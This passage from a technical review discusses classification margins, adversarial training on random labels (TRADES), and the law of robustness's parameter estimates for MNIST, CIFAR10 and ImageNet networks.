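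The mislabelled images had much smaller margins than the correctly labelled ones in the same network. The correctly labelled images also had smaller margins than in networks trained on clean data. On MNIST, the networks trained with wrong labels made 1,000 passes through the data, while those trained on clean data made 100. Longer training tends to increase margins, so the difference in training time probably doesn't explain why margins were smaller in the networks trained with wrong labels.

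### Distance between images is only part of the reason

An image's distance to the nearest image with a different label limits its margin, and wrong labels lower this limit by giving similar images different labels. On MNIST, Theunissen and colleagues found that the images with the smallest margins were often mislabelled digits and the correctly labelled digits close to them. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR10, where wrong labels lowered the limit substantially for relatively few images.

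Distance alone cannot explain the size of the margins. In a further experiment, Theunissen and colleagues kept the labels but replaced 20% of the MNIST images with Gaussian noise. Each noise image was at least 10 units from any training image with a different label, so a nearest-neighbour rule would give it a margin of at least 5. The networks' margins were nevertheless smaller for the noise images than for the real digits. Theunissen and colleagues suggest that training does little to increase the margin of a point so far from all the others.

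*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) likewise found that measured margins were far below the limit set by the nearest image with a different label. It also found that the distance to that image explained the margins particularly poorly for convolutional networks on CIFAR10. The networks are therefore much less stable at their training points than the positions of those points allow.

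### Training for stability on random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can memorise random labels stably when trained to do so, in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave the CIFAR10 images uniformly random labels and trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with about 36 million parameters. An attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly after a ten-step attack.

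They compared two forms of adversarial training. The standard form trains only on attacked images, and it failed to fit the random labels. The other, called TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the original and the attacked image. It fitted the random labels almost perfectly:

| Labels | Regularisation | Robust training accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
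|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | none | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | weight decay | 99.53% | 10.13% | 0.23% |
| Random | dropout | 92.23% | 9.04% | 0.17% |
| Random | augmentation | 86.10% | 9.71% | 0.24% |
| Random | augmentation and weight decay | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

With random labels, the network was as stable on the training images as with true labels, but less stable on new images. It classified 9.79% of the test images correctly by chance, and the attack changed about 98% of those predictions. With true labels, the attack changed about 52% of the correct predictions. The images, network and training method were the same, so the labels account for the difference. The network trained on random labels resembles the nearest-neighbour rule on random points, which has large margins at the training points but a small S.

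Dong and colleagues' conclusion that regularisation has no significant effect on memorisation is true of weight decay alone, but adding augmentation reduced robust training accuracy on random labels to about 70%, compared with 97% on true labels. Augmentation makes memorising harder because the classifier must also fit each random label to shifted and mirrored copies of its image.

The results also give indirect evidence about how far apart the images are. If two images with different labels differ by less than 16/255 in every pixel, some third image is within 8/255 of both, and the network would have to give it both labels. With random labels, 90% of all pairs have different labels, so such close pairs must be rare in CIFAR10, unless the attack missed many errors. TRADES also converged on random labels with changes of up to 16/255. At 32/255, neither method reached nearly 100% robust training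 accuracy even on the true labels, so that failure is weak evidence about memorising.

The figure of 99.55% may overstate how stable the memorised labels are, because it comes from a ten-step attack and stronger attacks exist. In a separate experiment with true labels and a smaller network, a stronger set of attacks lowered robust test accuracy from 44.92% to 41.84%.

### Why standard adversarial training failed

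Standard adversarial training succeeded on random labels with changes of 1/255 but failed at 2/255 and above. Larger networks, other optimisers and weaker attacks didn't help. TRADES succeeded with the same network, so the failure cannot be due to a lack of capacity.

Dong and colleagues attribute the standard method's failure to fit random labels to unstable gradients. A small change to the weights can change which attack is most effective, which abruptly changes the training gradient. TRADES avoids this early in training because its loss on the original images dominates. During the first 25 passes through the data, its accuracy on the original images rose while its robust accuracy did not, so the network fitted the labels first and widened the margins later. The standard method also fitted the random labels when Dong and colleagues started it with the loss on the original images and gradually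 switched to the loss on attacked images.

They also tested whether normalised weight norms can distinguish the two kinds of network after adversarial training, as these norms did after ordinary training in *Distribution of Classification Margins*. The norms could not. Some networks trained on random labels had a lower product of spectral norms, relative to their output margin, than networks trained on true labels. A generalisation bound based on this quantity would rank those networks in the wrong order.

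### Stability and network size

Von Berg and colleagues measured how class stability changes with network width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR10, and convolutional networks of width 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR10. Training continued until each network fitted at least 99% of its training labels. They then attacked the test images with several methods, allowing changes of length 0.01 to 2, and averaged the length of the smallest successful change over the images and five training runs.

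On CIFAR10, class stability and normalised co-stability both rose with network width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. Ordinary weight norms did not follow test accuracy in this way. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

The eight-layer MNIST networks were at first an exception to the pattern, since stability fell as the narrowest networks became wider. Narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed two. The extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage, because cross-entropy training keeps increasing the margins after the labels are correct. When von Berg and colleagues trained networks of every width for seven passes, stability rose with width across the whole range. It also rose with width among very wide networks, up to 16,384 units per layer, which needed similar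 training times.

The measured margins can be too high or too low. When an attack succeeds, the length of the change is an upper estimate of the margin. When all attacks fail, von Berg and colleagues record a margin of 2, which may be too low. Only these values of 2 are conservative lower bounds, although they describe all their values that way. All attacks failed on fewer than 10% of the images, mostly in the largest networks. Those networks may have larger margins, or they may just be harder to attack.

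None of these networks was trained on random labels. On MNIST, R_min (the smallest population error in the class) is probably close to zero, so the law imposes almost no restriction. On CIFAR10, the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, but this doesn't show that R_min is high, because the class may contain much better classifiers that training did not find. The law also doesn't imply that training will produce a more stable network when more parameters are available.

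The Gaussian experiment by von Berg and colleagues has the same limitation. However, they trained networks of every width for the same number of passes over the data, so training time cannot explain why the benefit of width disappeared at high variance. They say confirming this result would require more widths and more complex datasets.

The networks of Theunissen and colleagues are a better test in one respect, because many of their labels were wrong. Their average margins also grew with network size, for both mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The largest MNIST network had one hidden layer of 10,000 units, or about 8 million parameters, while nd for its training set was about 43 million. The margins therefore grew in the range where the law allows stability to increase with size. But these are margins at training images and do not measure S.

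### The effective dimension of images

The number of pixels is too large a value for d in these laws, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that the effective dimension is slightly above 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 40 for ImageNet, whose images have roughly 200,000 pixel values.

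For the law of robustness to hold with d equal to a low effective dimension, isoperimetry must hold on the lower-dimensional set. The scale of that set also matters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a sphere of radius r and dimension d behaves like one of radius 1 and dimension d/r², so a 40-dimensional set with a radius of 0.14 would act like one of radius 1 with about 2,000 dimensions.

Isoperimetry constrains every smooth function of the inputs, so a finite number of measurements cannot confirm it, but a single function can show that the constant c must be large. If images are rescaled so that the space of all possible pixel values has diameter 1, an image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and isoperimetry limits its variance to 4c/d. If brightness had a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs, d/c could be at most 400, however many pixels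 the images have. The law of robustness depends on d and c only through this ratio. The ratio could be higher if the images were treated as a mixture of clusters, each containing images of similar brightness.

Even at an effective dimension of ten, MNIST has too few images for crowding to matter. Von Berg and colleagues do not determine whether real datasets have the geometric structure that the laws require, or whether the laws fail when the effective dimension is small.

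### How many parameters MNIST and ImageNet would need

In a discussion they describe as highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke used effective dimensions to estimate how many parameters a robust image network needs. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, the number of images times the effective dimension (nd) is between about 1 million and 10 million.

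Bubeck and Sellke compared their estimate with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of several sizes to withstand attacks. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. The estimate is closer to these sizes than the 60,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per example. But Madry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on new images, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. Their attacks also limited the change to each pixel, whereas the law uses the total length of the change. Bubeck and Sellke also had to treat the few per cent of digits that are hard to classify as label noise.

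For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an effective dimension about 100 times smaller than the number of values per image. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were still too small.

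That suggestion depends heavily on the inputs to the estimate. The training set that Zhang and colleagues used has only 1.28 million images, and the cited estimate of the dimension is 40. The product nd then varies as follows:

| Training images | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

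In the last row, the networks of 2021 were already large enough, so we cannot tell from the estimate whether size limited their robustness.

Wu and colleagues object that much smaller models suffice in practice. They mention the CIFAR10 models with 1 million parameters, and models with 10 million to 100 million parameters that robustly fit ImageNet's roughly 10 million images. They give no source for these figures and don't specify how large a change the models withstand. For CIFAR10, 1 million parameters equals nd if the effective dimension d is 20, so this figure alone doesn't contradict the isoperimetric law. For ImageNet, the figures imply a d between 1 and 10, which is below the estimate of 40.

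The law would allow smaller models anyway, because most of the labels are correct. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets has wrong labels or other errors. With two classes and 3.3% wrong labels, the noise level σ² is about 0.13. Bubeck and Sellke's sharper bound then requires about an eighth as many parameters for a perfect fit with L of order 1 as it would with coin-flip labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

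The random-label experiments by Dong and colleagues avoid the problem of clean labels, but they don't test the factor d either. The Wide ResNet has about a quarter of the 154 million parameters that nd gives for CIFAR10 if d is the number of pixel values. With TRADES training, it fitted random labels even when the attack could make any change of length up to 1. The space of all CIFAR10 images has diameter √d, or about 55, so after rescaling to diameter 1 the attack has radius μ = 1/√d. The earlier bound for robust memorisation requires log|F| to be at least about ndμ²/(4c), which becomes n/(4c) at this radius because d cancels. With c = 1, this is below the 0.69n needed to memorise two-class labels without any margin. At attack sizes this small, the law does not require a network with nd parameters. Testing the factor d would require random labels and a much larger radius.

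### Robustness on new images

Even when trained on true labels, the networks in these experiments can be almost perfectly robust on their training images and much less robust on new ones. Dong and colleagues studied how this gap develops during adversarial training. When they trained a smaller network with the standard method, its robust test accuracy on CIFAR10 peaked at 52.64% and then fell to 44.92% as training continued.

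Dong and colleagues attribute the fall in robust test accuracy to memorising labels that are unsuitable for attacked images. After an attack, an image near the true boundary between two classes may no longer clearly belong to its labelled class, but the network is still trained to predict that class confidently. Two findings support this explanation. Accuracy did not fall when the allowed changes were small, and largely the same images were difficult for two independently trained networks. Labels that are correct for the original images can therefore act like noisy labels in adversarial training. Dong and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to an average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. With this penalty, robust test accuracy peaked at 55.79% and ended at 54.83%.

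Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, smoothness and robust accuracy on new inputs an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for squared error. The robust error of a function f is its average squared error when an attack moves each input by up to ρ to make the error as large as possible.

1. If f has training error R̂ and Lipschitz constant L, an attack changes each output by at most Lρ. The robust training error is therefore at most (√R̂ + Lρ)².
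2. On new inputs, the robust error is at least the noise level σ², because even without an attack no function has a lower error.
3. The gap between the two is therefore at least σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)².

If a function fits coin-flip labels perfectly, with L = 5 and ρ = 0.1, its robust error is at most 0.25 on the training data and at least 1 on new inputs. So a function can be smooth and robust at every training point and still fail on new inputs, as the network trained on random CIFAR10 labels did.

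More and colleagues then bound how well robust losses can fit random signs. The worst loss near an input is the larger of two ordinary losses, one at the highest value f takes within distance ρ and one at the lowest. As functions of the input, these highest and lowest values are Lipschitz with the same constant as f, so allowing attacks at most doubles the bound on the Rademacher complexity. They conclude that the minimum L is still of order n^(1/d), as in the crowding bound of Wu and colleagues.

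When they consider only functions with limited robust error on the population, their lower bound on L depends on ρ. For a nearly perfect fit, it levels off at about σ/ρ, however large n becomes. This happens because the lower bound on the gap in step 3 is no longer positive once Lρ reaches σ. They attribute the change to looking more closely at the functions that training might reach, but those functions also fit the unattacked data below the noise level, so the bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to them and keeps growing with n. Neither version involves the number of parameters, so neither explains why robust test accuracy rose with network size on MNIST.
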